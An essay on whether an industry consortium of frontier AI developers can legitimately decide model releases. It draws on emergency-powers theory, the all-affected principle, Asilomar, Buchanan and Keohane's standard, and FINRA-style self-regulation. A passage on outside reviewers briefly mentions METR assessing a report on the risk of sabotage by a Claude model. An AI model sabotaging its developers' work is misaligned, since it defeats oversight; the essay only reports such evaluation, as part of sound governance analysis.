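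Necessity is the hardest of these limits for a release decision to keep meeting over time, because holding a model back gains time. An urgent danger may excuse a developer from consulting anyone in the first days, but once the model is secure on the developer's own servers, there is usually time to ask legislators, foreign governments or the owners of vulnerable systems what should happen next. The remaining deadline is the arrival of rival models, which Anthropic estimated in June to be six to twelve months away, and that is ample time for a public hearing, though short for writing a law.

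Mittiga also argues that a government cannot claim emergency powers against a danger it caused. In October 2019 the Chilean government met peaceful student protests over metro fares with militarised police, then declared martial law when the unrest grew. Mittiga denies that the emergency made this legitimate, because the government was the main source of the threat and had gentler options. This limit matters for frontier developers because they build the models whose dangers they offer to manage. They can answer that others would build such models anyway, and for any one company this may well be true. The answer is weaker for a consortium of the leading developers, because its members could also agree to slow down.

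Mittiga's critics dispute whether less democracy produces more safety. ZNetwork's *Eco-authoritarianism or real upgraded democracy* replies that Western states have failed on climate because they are not democratic enough. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025) argues that democracies may do better on average, but that fossil-fuel interests can capture democratic and authoritarian governments alike. The risk of capture is the more damaging point for an industry body, because the companies' interest in the result remains when the public is excluded from a release decision, and may then go unopposed.

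### Who declares the emergency and who ends it

Even if a true emergency justifies a decision without the public, someone has to judge that there is one. Friedrich Hayek, in a passage that the Mises Institute reproduces, says that emergencies have always served as the pretext for eroding liberty, and that whoever holds emergency powers can easily prolong the emergency. He also thought this danger could be avoided by having one body declare the emergency and another receive the powers.

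The classic example is the Roman dictatorship, which John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino analysed in *The Law of the Exception* (2004). When the Senate judged that the republic was in danger, it called on the consuls, the two chief magistrates, to name a dictator, so the people who declared the emergency did not wield the emergency powers. The dictator could override ordinary legal protections to deal with the crisis, but he could not change the constitution. He had to leave office within six months and could not extend his own term.

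Historians disagree about how much the formal rules mattered. In *Aims and Methods of Legal History*, van den Berge argues that informal restraints, rather than legal ones, controlled the Roman dictator. If he is right, a consortium could copy the six-month limit into its charter and still lack what made Romans respect it.

By contrast, a consortium would declare its own emergencies. Its members would write the test for danger, run it or choose who runs it, announce that a model had failed, and then hold the model back. Even if they did this honestly every time, a newcomer whose model they stopped could not tell whether the danger was real or the alarm just served the members' interests. The obvious fix is to let the consortium raise the alarm and have a body with no product to sell confirm it within days.

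The powers need limits too. A finding that a model is dangerous supports pausing its general release, but it doesn't settle who should have access in the meantime. The risk of cyberattacks was a reason for Anthropic to keep Mythos Preview from the public, but not to give JPMorganChase access before a smaller bank. A consortium that handed out early access would be distributing a valuable advantage and would need a separate justification for its choices.

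Ending the emergency may be harder than declaring it. Wars and floods end, but there will probably always be a newer model with some dangerous skill. Mittiga says the fight against terrorism, a threat with no clear boundary, has kept the United States in a continuous state of exception since 2001. "Dangerous capability" could become a permanent emergency in the same way. Afterwards, someone outside the consortium should be able to see the test results, publish a judgement and penalise a bad decision, though it may be hard to show that a hold prevented a disaster.

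Public authorities do not automatically meet these conditions. When the federal government shut down Anthropic's models in the summer, it found the danger, used the power and decided when to stop using it.

A consortium's best reply is to have every hold expire on a fixed date unless reviewers whom the members did not appoint agree to renew it. The members could still impose a hold within hours, which is the main advantage of having them decide. For the expiry date to be meaningful, the consortium would have to publish when the period starts, which the government did not do for GPT-5.6.

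When a hold on a model expires, each developer is again free to release it on its own judgement, and the 41% problem returns. If one of them publishes the weights, no later review can undo it. Rome did not face this risk in the same form, because the ordinary magistrates carried on when a dictator's term ended. A safer design would end the consortium's power on the fixed date, pass the decision to the outside reviewers, and extend the hold briefly while they decide. The reviewers would need the legal power to enforce that extension, and enough staff and computing to check the tests independently. CAISI is the nearest existing candidate, provided that it gets both the power and the resources.

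## The case that the public must have a say

Reviewers with no product to sell would remove a conflict of interest, but a few experts would still be deciding for everyone else. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects to small groups making such choices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin answers that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and has the same complaint about the federal officials who settled the White House accord with the companies in private.

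Someone who holds the input view could agree with Altman that the benefits are worth the harm and still object. On this view, the people who may suffer the harm should have a say in whether to accept it.

### Who counts as affected

*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) borrows an example from a novel in which a billionaire in Texas shoots sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, giving some regions a milder climate and others worse storms. Even if every American approved, people in the stormier regions would have had no say over something that could ruin them. The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, so these people should have had a say. The idea appears in Justinian's code of Roman law. Its best-known modern form comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl, who framed it as a right to participate in any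 government whose decisions affect you.

A frontier release is similar, since one company's decision may help or harm people all over the world. Some theorists prefer a narrower rule, under which only the people an authority commands are entitled to a say. A consortium commands only developers, so under that rule a patient would have no say even if a hacker used a released model to shut down their hospital. The input view of release decisions therefore needs the wider principle that everyone affected is entitled to a say.

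The wider principle is awkward to apply. Dahl thought it was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he listed some odd consequences. He asked whether people who pay more tax should get more influence over taxes, and he recalled a Latin American friend saying, half seriously, that his own people ought to vote in US elections. The philosopher Robert Goodin accepts this kind of conclusion and would give everyone in the world a vote, through representatives, on any decision that might affect them.

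Other versions are less demanding. They may cover only a person's most important interests, or give more influence to people with more at stake. They may also require something weaker than a vote, such as a right to speak at a hearing or a duty on the decision-maker to examine the effects on outsiders. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) argues that neither principle settles in general who should take part, because democracy rests on several different values. Fung and Gray describe a modest use for the all-affected principle, as a tripwire that signals a possible problem when a decision threatens the important interests of people who have no influence over it. Frontier releases clearly meet this test, but the test doesn't determine whether the remedy is a vote, a hearing or something else.

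### Knowing best and being in charge

Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, draws a different lesson from medicine than Raz, whose patient does better by following a competent doctor. A doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from skill. Most people have never consented to the government that rules them, so political authority needs another basis, and Estlund argues that expertise alone cannot provide it: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring a right to rule from knowing what should be done.

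In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan wrote that if someone really does know best, that seems a much better reason to put them in charge than the other side having more people.

Estlund accepts that some people know better than others. He rests democracy on more than numbers, claiming that a justification for authority must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. He disqualifies the views of people who are crazy or vicious, such as those who want their own race to rule others, but a view can be mistaken and still qualify. If one religion were true, its believers would be experts on God's will, yet an atheist could reasonably doubt their doctrine, so they would have no right to coerce the atheist on the basis of it.

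A reasonable person could doubt that the companies in a consortium would judge releases fairly, however good their evaluators, because each company profits from its own releases and loses from its rivals'. On Estlund's account, that doubt is enough to defeat a claim to rule based on expertise, even if the evaluators are fair.

Estlund still wants good decisions. If fairness were all that mattered, tossing a coin would be as good as an election, but no one would accept a coin toss on whether to release a dangerous model. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A verdict binds people because trials tend to find the truth, but a jailer who thinks the jury got it wrong must still keep the prisoner locked up. Likewise, a developer should obey a legislature's decision to block its model even if it thinks the decision is mistaken.

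A drawback of this view is that it may rule out the most accurate procedure. Estlund requires only that democracy do better than chance and be the best of the procedures acceptable to all qualified points of view. He grants that a group of experts might do better. The difference may be tolerable in tax policy, but people could die because of it if the decision is whether to release a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Estlund says there must be limits to how bad a democratic decision can be and still bind people, and a reckless release might well exceed them.

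### Good performance without a mandate

De Jongh and Theuns (2017) argue in *Democratic Legitimacy, Desirability, and Deficit in EU Governance* that good results can show that a governing body is desirable, but not that it is legitimate. Following the philosopher Michael Oakeshott, they separate the question of how a governing body must be set up and authorised to count as legitimate from the question of what it should do. Results answer only the second question, and de Jongh and Theuns call "output legitimacy" an oxymoron. By this argument, an unelected industry body could not gain legitimacy through a good record.

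De Jongh and Theuns test the idea that output counts towards democratic legitimacy with two imaginary bodies. Body A scores 6 out of 10 on input and throughput but only 3 on output. Body B scores 4 on input and throughput and 8 on output. If output counts towards the total, B can rank as more democratically legitimate than A, although its people have less control over it. De Jongh and Theuns find this absurd. By their reasoning, SAFA could stop ten dangerous releases in a row without becoming any more democratic.

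This is a good objection to calling such a record democratic, but a defender of the output view can reply that Raz never claimed his authorities were democratic, only that people had reason to follow them. To refute him, one would also have to show that a body with this much power needs *democratic* legitimacy in particular. De Jongh and Theuns also qualify Oakeshott's view. They ask why citizens should recognise a government that cannot keep them physically safe, and they would rather study how performance and authorisation affect each other than separate the two completely.

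Companies also cannot gain the missing authorisation by behaving well. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, distinguish "democratic agents", whom others have authorised to decide on their behalf, from "agents of democracy", who strengthen values such as transparency and accountability. Technology companies have influence because of their knowledge and market power, but nobody authorised them to decide for others. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic published every SAFA test result, they could become agents of democracy, but they would still represent only themselves.

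Elected governments sometimes give authority to private organisations. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor humanitarian law. Erman and Furendal note that states usually delegate such powers to civil-society organisations with a moral mission, rather than to companies, and they think technology companies have little prospect of gaining authority this way.

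### Experts can estimate a risk but not choose it

Release decisions involve more than technical questions, even when experts agree on the risks and benefits. Suppose they agree that a new medical model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that kills 10 million people, which amounts to 1,000 expected deaths. They also expect it to save 1,500 lives. Releasing it would therefore save a net 500 lives on average.

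People can disagree about whether to release the model without making any mistake in arithmetic or biology. Someone who wants the fewest expected deaths would release it, as they would at any risk below 1.5 in 10,000. Another reasonable person might think a death in a mass catastrophe is twice as bad as other deaths, perhaps because such a disaster would also wreck the society that survives it. They would then count the expected harm as 2,000 deaths and would not release the model. A third person might refuse any chance above 1 in 100,000 of losing 10 million people, whatever the benefits.

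Repeating the gamble sharpens the disagreement. If developers release a hundred such models and the risks are independent, there is a 99% chance that nobody dies in a disaster and about 150,000 people are saved, and a 1% chance of at least one disaster that kills 10 million. On average, release still saves more lives than it takes.

Who bears the risk also matters. If the 1,500 people are patients in rich countries and most of the 10 million live in countries whose hospitals cannot afford the model, the second group could fairly say that others are gambling with their lives. Experts can help estimate how the risk is distributed, but they have no special knowledge of whether that distribution is fair.

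The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports a survey in which US national security professionals estimated the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe and, separately, said how much of that risk they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Most put the risk at or above the level they would tolerate. Experts can be better than laypeople at estimating the risk, but their opinions on how much risk is tolerable count no more than anyone else's.

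### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a survey of 1,690 US adults conducted on 18 and 19 June. Eighty per cent wanted federal officials to be able to stop a release if the system was "found to pose a risk". Asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree over safety, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies and 35% were not sure. Forty-three per cent thought the main purpose of the rules that AI companies have proposed for their own industry was to benefit the companies, while 9% thought it was to protect the public. Reasonable doubters of the kind Estlund describes are therefore easy to find.

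Later polls found a similar wish for caution. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll, published on 8 October, in which 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Austin cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

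We should be careful with some poll results because of how the questions were worded. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a group launched by Alex Bores, who had run for Congress against heavy opposition from the AI industry. Voters in both parties agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Few people are likely to choose the billionaires when the question is worded that way. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

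There is also some evidence that Americans want to leave room for expertise. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), respondents thought that public policy debates on AI should focus 57% on science and 42% on the public's values.

Such polls measure what people believe about who should decide, but they do not give anyone the right to decide. Respondents have no duty to learn about the question and cannot hold a pollster to account for what follows. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach, but they disagreed about who should regulate.

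More importantly, the 80% who would let the government block a system "found to pose a risk" did not say how much risk, and every frontier model poses some. Someone who would take the gamble in the last example could have answered yes, and so could someone who would refuse it.

### What developers have asked the public

Some developers have gone further than polls. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI "constitution", a document that guides how a model behaves. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography. The public's principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic then trained one model on each set. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on nine social dimensions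 and did as well on language and reasoning.

Abiri (2026) notes in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment. Abiri credits the company with explaining its intentions so fully, but argues that transparency is not authorisation. Participants had shown that the public could contribute something useful, and the company remained free to ignore it.

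Other developers' efforts had similar limits. Meta piloted citizens' assemblies, and OpenAI funded research on democratic ways of governing AI. Cohen and Suzor (2024) observe in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* that companies tend to consult people quickly on narrow questions and rarely let them set the agenda. The company also decides which recommendations are feasible. None of the three developers asked the public whether to release a particular model, or promised to follow the answer.

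*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that citizens in a democracy can withdraw their consent as well as give it, so people also need a way to raise problems with AI systems after release. This could work for a model on a developer's own servers, but hardly for published weights.

### Asilomar and the neighbours

Biologists faced a similar problem half a century ago, when they had just learned to splice genes from one organism into another. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the riskiest experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. In February 1975 about 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace the pause with rules. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria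 unlikely to survive outside them, and scientists would put off the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar guidelines for the research it funded.

An industry body could cite Asilomar in its favour, since the scientists who understood the danger paused their work before any law required them to. Senator Edward Kennedy called their effort commendable but inadequate. He said that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause, making public policy in private. The organisers had also limited the meeting to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the alteration of human genes. Kennedy's criticism applies even more strongly to a consortium of AI companies, because most of the Asilomar scientists worked at universities and had less money at stake in the rules they wrote.

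People who lived near the laboratories soon asked for a say too. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier gene-splicing work in the city and appointed a panel of residents to study it. The members were laypeople, including a nurse and a structural engineer. After questioning scientists on both sides for months, they had learned enough to recommend letting the work go ahead with safeguards beyond those of the NIH. The council wrote these safeguards into law in February 1977.

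### Speed, secrecy and foresight

Cambridge took about seven months, which would use up most or all of the head start that Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to have over its rivals. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that rules written for one generation of models need substantial revision for the next.

The public can have a say without voting on each model. A legislature or citizens' assembly could decide in advance how large a risk to accept, for what benefits, and who may bear it. Testers could then apply that threshold to a new model within days. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) makes a similar proposal for model behaviour, in which citizens help write the principles that developers must use in training.

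The weak point of an advance rule is that it depends on an estimate of the risk. In the medical example, a risk of 1 in 10,000 is low enough for someone who wants the fewest expected deaths, but a risk of 2 in 10,000 is not. If testers cannot tell from the evidence which figure is right, whoever picks the number makes the decision, and the public's threshold may constrain very little. The rule would therefore also have to specify what testers should do when they are unsure.

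Secrecy is a more limited obstacle to public participation. A public hearing should not reveal an unrepaired flaw in hospital software, but citizens can debate how much risk to accept without seeing the flaw. Juries and legislators already hear some evidence in private. A government or company can more easily justify withholding the details of an attack than withholding the standard it uses to judge a model.

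There is evidence from other fields that voters undervalue prevention, and AI's low ranking in Gold's poll suggests that few would punish a politician for neglecting it. But developers also have reason to be short-sighted, because a delay costs them revenue now, and the 2026 polls give little sign that the public is more eager than the companies for risky releases. Inattention seems to be a greater danger than recklessness, and a citizens' assembly that pays people for their time would help to reduce it.

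### People who cannot vote in the United States

The hardest reply to answer is that the affected-persons principle also counts against national democracy. Only about one person in 25 lives in the United States. If Congress set the threshold, an American majority could, by the rules of American democracy, accept a gamble whose worst effects would fall abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises this problem for national AI projects, in which one country may end up making decisions that affect all of humanity.

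A vote in Congress would therefore only partly satisfy the principle, and a decision by a consortium of American companies would satisfy it even less, because the consortium would answer to fewer people. A world election on frontier models is not going to happen soon, but the weaker forms of influence that Fung and Gray describe are feasible. Before the United States or a consortium cleared a dangerous model, other governments could have a right to see the evidence and argue against release, and the decision-maker could have a duty to answer them in public. People abroad would still have no vote, but the decision-maker would have to explain to them why the risk was worth taking.

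## The case for fair and open process

A duty to explain a decision to people who had no vote on it concerns throughput legitimacy. One view of industry bodies builds on such duties and holds that a private body can earn a limited right to decide through the way it decides, as long as outsiders can check and challenge its work. The most useful standard for testing this view comes from Buchanan and Keohane, who wrote it for bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

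### A standard for bodies without voters

These institutions affect billions of people who never elected them. Buchanan and Keohane think demanding worldwide democracy would be pointless, because there is no global public that debates common questions and no structure through which such a public could exercise control. They propose three conditions instead.

Minimal moral acceptability requires an institution not to persist in serious injustices, especially violations of the least disputed human rights, such as the right to physical security. A consortium that wrongly cleared one model for release could still meet this condition, but one that kept exposing people to lethal attacks it could foresee would not.

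Comparative benefit means that the institution provides something people could not get without it. The institution's claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would do significantly better and switching would not be too burdensome. SAFA would therefore have to do better than a well-funded CAISI, not just better than companies deciding alone.

An institution lacks integrity when there is a glaring gap between what it does and what it professes. Buchanan and Keohane's example is the United Nations Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food while it was under sanctions. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his circle, and UN oversight bodies did not follow their own procedures for accountability.

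An institution can fall short on one condition and still be legitimate if the alternatives are bad enough and it can correct the fault. The greater difficulty is that outsiders seldom know enough to judge. Buchanan and Keohane therefore look at whether the institution gives outsiders the information they would need, which is easier to observe. If a seller won't let a mechanic inspect a used car, the buyer can reasonably infer that something is wrong with it. Likewise, if an institution persistently withholds this information, outsiders can presume that it is illegitimate.

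Outsiders must also be able to dispute whom the institution answers to. For a long time, the World Bank was highly accountable to its biggest donors, so it had to act in line with their interests. SAFA could be accountable to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way.

The standard is hard to apply to a private body. Buchanan and Keohane presume that a global institution is illegitimate unless democratic states continue to consent to it, and no state has consented to SAFA. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both a strong government and a genuine democratic public. But SAFA's founders are based in a country with an elected government, which makes it harder to excuse them from getting its consent.

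### When procedure becomes an excuse

Steffek (2019), in *The limits of proceduralism*, objects to the concept of throughput legitimacy itself. He thinks it became popular because it suits the study of governance, since governance is procedure and scholars can use throughput to judge which procedures are good. In his view, it "lends itself to apologetic uses" when scholars apply it as a standard tailored to unelected expert bodies.

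With SAFA, procedure could easily become a substitute for democracy without anyone having argued that it should. The companies could publish minutes, invite comments and hold hearings, and be rated highly for all of it, while nobody asked why three companies were making the decision in the first place. Steffek also complains that the concept's boundaries are unclear. A hearing for hospital patients, for example, could count as participation or as openness, so a consortium might take credit for it twice.

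Some evidence supports his worry. *The Dilemmas of Pursuing ‘Throughput Legitimacy’ through Participatory Mechanisms* compares two schemes that expert bodies used to involve civil society. One was a classic case of "window dressing" and the other came closer to best practice, but they shared several weaknesses, and both relied on backstage negotiation to keep participants on board.

Schmidt and Wood largely accept the theoretical criticism. They reply that throughput was never meant to replace votes or results, and that it helps critics find faults that the other two standards miss, such as a process that distorts what citizens asked for. They think it is indispensable where voters are far removed from administrators and where results are hard to determine in the short term. Both conditions closely match those of decisions to release frontier AI.

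This reply supports a consortium's critics more than the consortium itself. Secret criteria are a good reason to reject its decisions, but publishing the criteria only removes that objection. At most, good process could justify the claim that developers should respect a particular decision while no better-authorised body is available to make it.

### One release from start to finish

Suppose Alder, one of five members of a consortium, wants to publish the weights of a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Buchanan and Keohane call for public reasons and suggest adapting "notice and comment" from administrative law, in which an agency publishes a draft rule and takes objections before it settles the final version. They do not lay down a procedure for such cases, so the other steps below are one way to meet their standard.

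The consortium publishes its criteria long before Alder's model exists. They cover which skills count as dangerous, how testers will measure them, how much risk is too much, and what happens if the tests are inconclusive. Members take comments on a draft and answer them. Settling the criteria early stops members from making them stricter for a newcomer or looser for a friend. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that the IMF in the 1990s systematically relaxed its lending standards for countries with rich and powerful patrons.

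When Alder applies for release, it loses its vote. Suppose again that each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe. If Alder could vote and always backed its own product, a majority of five would need only two of the other four developers to make that mistake, which happens 5.2% of the time. Without Alder's vote, release requires three of those four to make the mistake, and the chance falls to 0.4%.

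The drawback is that Alder's rivals now decide alone, and they gain from delay. Two objections are enough to block a model, so if each rival objected to safe models 30% of the time, the consortium would hold back 35% of them. The remaining steps have to restrain the rivals as well as Alder.

Outside evaluators test the model, and Alder neither chooses them nor pays them directly. They run the published tests and some of their own, to catch what a shared benchmark would miss. The philosopher Monaghan argues that a procedure makes its results legitimate only if it is reliable, has not failed predictably, and its failures do not fall disproportionately on certain people. Suppose the consortium knew that its tests missed flaws in old hospital equipment, and that such equipment was most common in poor countries. If it cleared Alder's model on those tests and attackers then exploited such flaws,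 the failure would have been predictable and would have fallen disproportionately on people in poor countries.

The four voters then publish their reasons, naming the criterion they applied, the evidence for their finding and the benefits that would be lost under a hold. A member that wants to stop Alder for commercial reasons now has to make a safety argument, and it will be held to that argument when its own model comes up for a vote.

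Suppose the vote is three to one for a hold, and the dissenter records why it disagrees and how likely it thinks serious harm would be. The record prevents the majority from presenting a disputed judgement as unanimous and gives reviewers a starting point. If a rival later publishes a similar model, everyone can compare the estimates with what happened.

Alder can appeal to a panel whose members took no part in the vote. A hospital association should have the same right when the consortium clears a model. If only developers could appeal, the panel would correct mistaken holds but never mistaken clearances, which would bias the process towards release. Since no panel can recall published weights, Alder would have to wait until the appeal period ended before publishing them.

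Finally, the hold has a review date, perhaps ninety days away, so it cannot become permanent through neglect. On that date, reviewers can also narrow access to a model that Alder keeps on its own servers if customers have misused it.

The process can be quick because the members have already argued over the criteria. Two weeks of tests, a few days to vote and give reasons, and ten days for lodging an appeal come to less than a month, about as long as the federal government's review period. An appeal might add two weeks.

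### Evidence that the public cannot see

Written reasons have limited use if readers cannot check the evidence behind them, but some of that evidence should stay private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping information confidential. Some could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's and let them publish their conclusions.

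METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this works in practice. It estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which bears on how soon more dangerous models will arrive, but did not review a release. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them.

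METR could share its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping research methods from rivals might slow a dangerous race, but it also protects Anthropic's lead. Outsiders cannot tell how much each motive mattered without seeing the redacted evidence.

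The same problem would be worse inside a consortium. The four members voting on Alder's model are the companies Alder most wants to keep its methods from. They would have to either vote without the evidence or learn a competitor's secrets. That is a strong reason to have people from outside the industry read the full file, and perhaps make the decision.

### Reviewers, lists and delays

METR's work shows what cleared reviewers can add. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had boosted its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.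 Readers of the public report could not have known that the estimate was so close to two.

Reviewers with this kind of access have also publicly disagreed with the company they were reviewing. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence about the overall risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

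The arrangement's weakness is that the company controls access. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. Few people are qualified for these reviews, so conflicts will recur. METR's head was among the possible scientific advisers to SAFA.

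A consortium could reduce this dependence by making access a condition of membership, so that no company could withdraw it after a bad review. It should also admit several reviewers. Buchanan and Keohane see an advantage in many outside observers who each have some of the information, because insiders cannot predict what the observers will piece together and so have reason to behave well.

The terms of redaction also matter. In October, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto what METR published and could demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. For the November assessment, METR wrote that the company could redact any non-public information. Work on that assessment had begun in August,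 which may explain the difference. A narrow list at least lets METR say whether a redaction falls within the agreed categories, while an open-ended right gives it no standard for judging one.

The easiest remedy is to state publicly what is missing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers still could not check the conclusion, but they knew how much they were relying on METR's judgement. In March, METR (2026) had also read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by a Claude model and described the redactions in its public review.

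Such an account can omit evidence that the company never wrote into the report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, yet relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave that evidence out. A consortium's account of what it withheld should therefore cover everything the voters relied on, including evidence that appears in no document.

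Delayed publication suits information that becomes harmless with time. A consortium can describe a software flaw once the owners have repaired it, and figures on Anthropic's research in 2026 will probably be little use to a competitor in two years. However, a method for making a pathogen stays dangerous. Delay also doesn't help someone who wanted to object before Alder published its weights, although voters may take more care if they know their reasons will eventually be published.

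Buchanan and Keohane accept that openness can do harm, for instance by leading negotiators to posture aggressively in public. They still want a "very strong but rebuttable presumption of transparency", because the public can correct the harms of too much openness through further discussion but has no democratic remedy for secret action. On that view, a company that wants to withhold evidence should have to justify doing so. METR can currently call a redaction unjustified but cannot reverse it. A consortium could give the power to reverse redactions to someone independent of both METR and the company, who would read the disputed passage in private, as judges do with confidential documents.

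### The record of Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has put some of this into practice. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Meta must follow the board's orders to leave a post up or take it down, and it has adopted roughly 75% of the non-binding recommendations in whole or in part.

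The 75% is the Board's own count, and Yoshino and Lemos are members of the Board. The figure may still be right, but "in part" could mean anything from most of a proposal to a minor change of wording. The percentage also counts every recommendation equally, so Meta could have adopted some 225 easy ones and refused the 75 or so it found most burdensome. An outside researcher could settle this by classifying each recommendation and Meta's response to it, and an AI body should publish its records in a form that makes this easy.

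The Board has issued around thirty decisions a year since Meta launched it in 2019, a tiny number compared with the disputes over posts. That rate might be enough for frontier models, since there are far fewer releases to review. Timing is a greater obstacle to copying the Board. Meta can restore a post it wrongly took down, but a ruling is too late once a developer has published dangerous weights. Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to set up oversight before a catastrophe, with published reasons and standards that a company cannot change for its own convenience.

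They also want AI companies to separate binding decisions from advisory ones, and it matters a lot which decisions are binding. An AI body with powers like the Board's could block a particular model but only advise on the thresholds for judging all the others. If developers kept control of the thresholds, they could obey an unwelcome ruling and then loosen them for the next model.

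## The case for a private body under public supervision

A developer could not loosen a threshold after an unwelcome ruling if a government agency had to approve the change. Agency approval would also connect the body to voters, which fair procedure alone cannot do. On this view, an industry body can get its input legitimacy from an elected government that creates, supervises and can overrule it, so it does not need voters of its own. The United States already has such bodies, known as self-regulatory organisations (SROs), in finance, electricity and horse racing.

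### From the voter to the broker

FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for brokers, is a private corporation funded by its member firms. Congress, which voters elect, wrote the laws that let private bodies regulate brokers, and since 1983 it has required brokers to join one. The president, also elected, appoints the members of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) with the Senate's consent. FINRA's rules have the force of law once the SEC approves them, and the SEC can add to them or delete parts. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

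A broker who dislikes a FINRA rule cannot vote out FINRA's board, but elected officials who answer to the broker as a voter have the power to change the rule.

SAFA, as reported, would be a private body without public supervision. No statute would create it, no agency would approve its rules, and no developer would have to join. The companies have not described any route of appeal. The White House encouraged them to agree on standards, but it gave SAFA no powers and kept no right to overrule it. If Congress or an agency later adopted some of SAFA's standards, only those standards would gain public authority, and only from then on.

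### Three designs

*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, July 2026) describes what a supervised self-regulatory organization (SRO) would need. A supervisor, built from part of CAISI, would approve every rule. It could also require the SRO to write a rule on a given topic by a deadline, and write its own if the SRO's was inadequate. This supervision serves input legitimacy because voters' authority would enter through it.

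Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three seats. FINRA's board, for comparison, has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. This majority would mainly serve the negative half of output legitimacy, the check on self-interest. It would add little input legitimacy, because the independent governors would not represent anyone. A candidate for an independent seat would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independents, and the supervisor could only veto the choice. The majority is also narrow enough that, on a board like FINRA's, the 10 industry governors voting together would need only two of the 12 public governors to win.

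A developer could appeal a ruling to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor, then to a federal court. These appeals serve accountability, which is part of throughput legitimacy. Thomas describes no equivalent appeal for a hospital that thinks the SRO has wrongly cleared a model.

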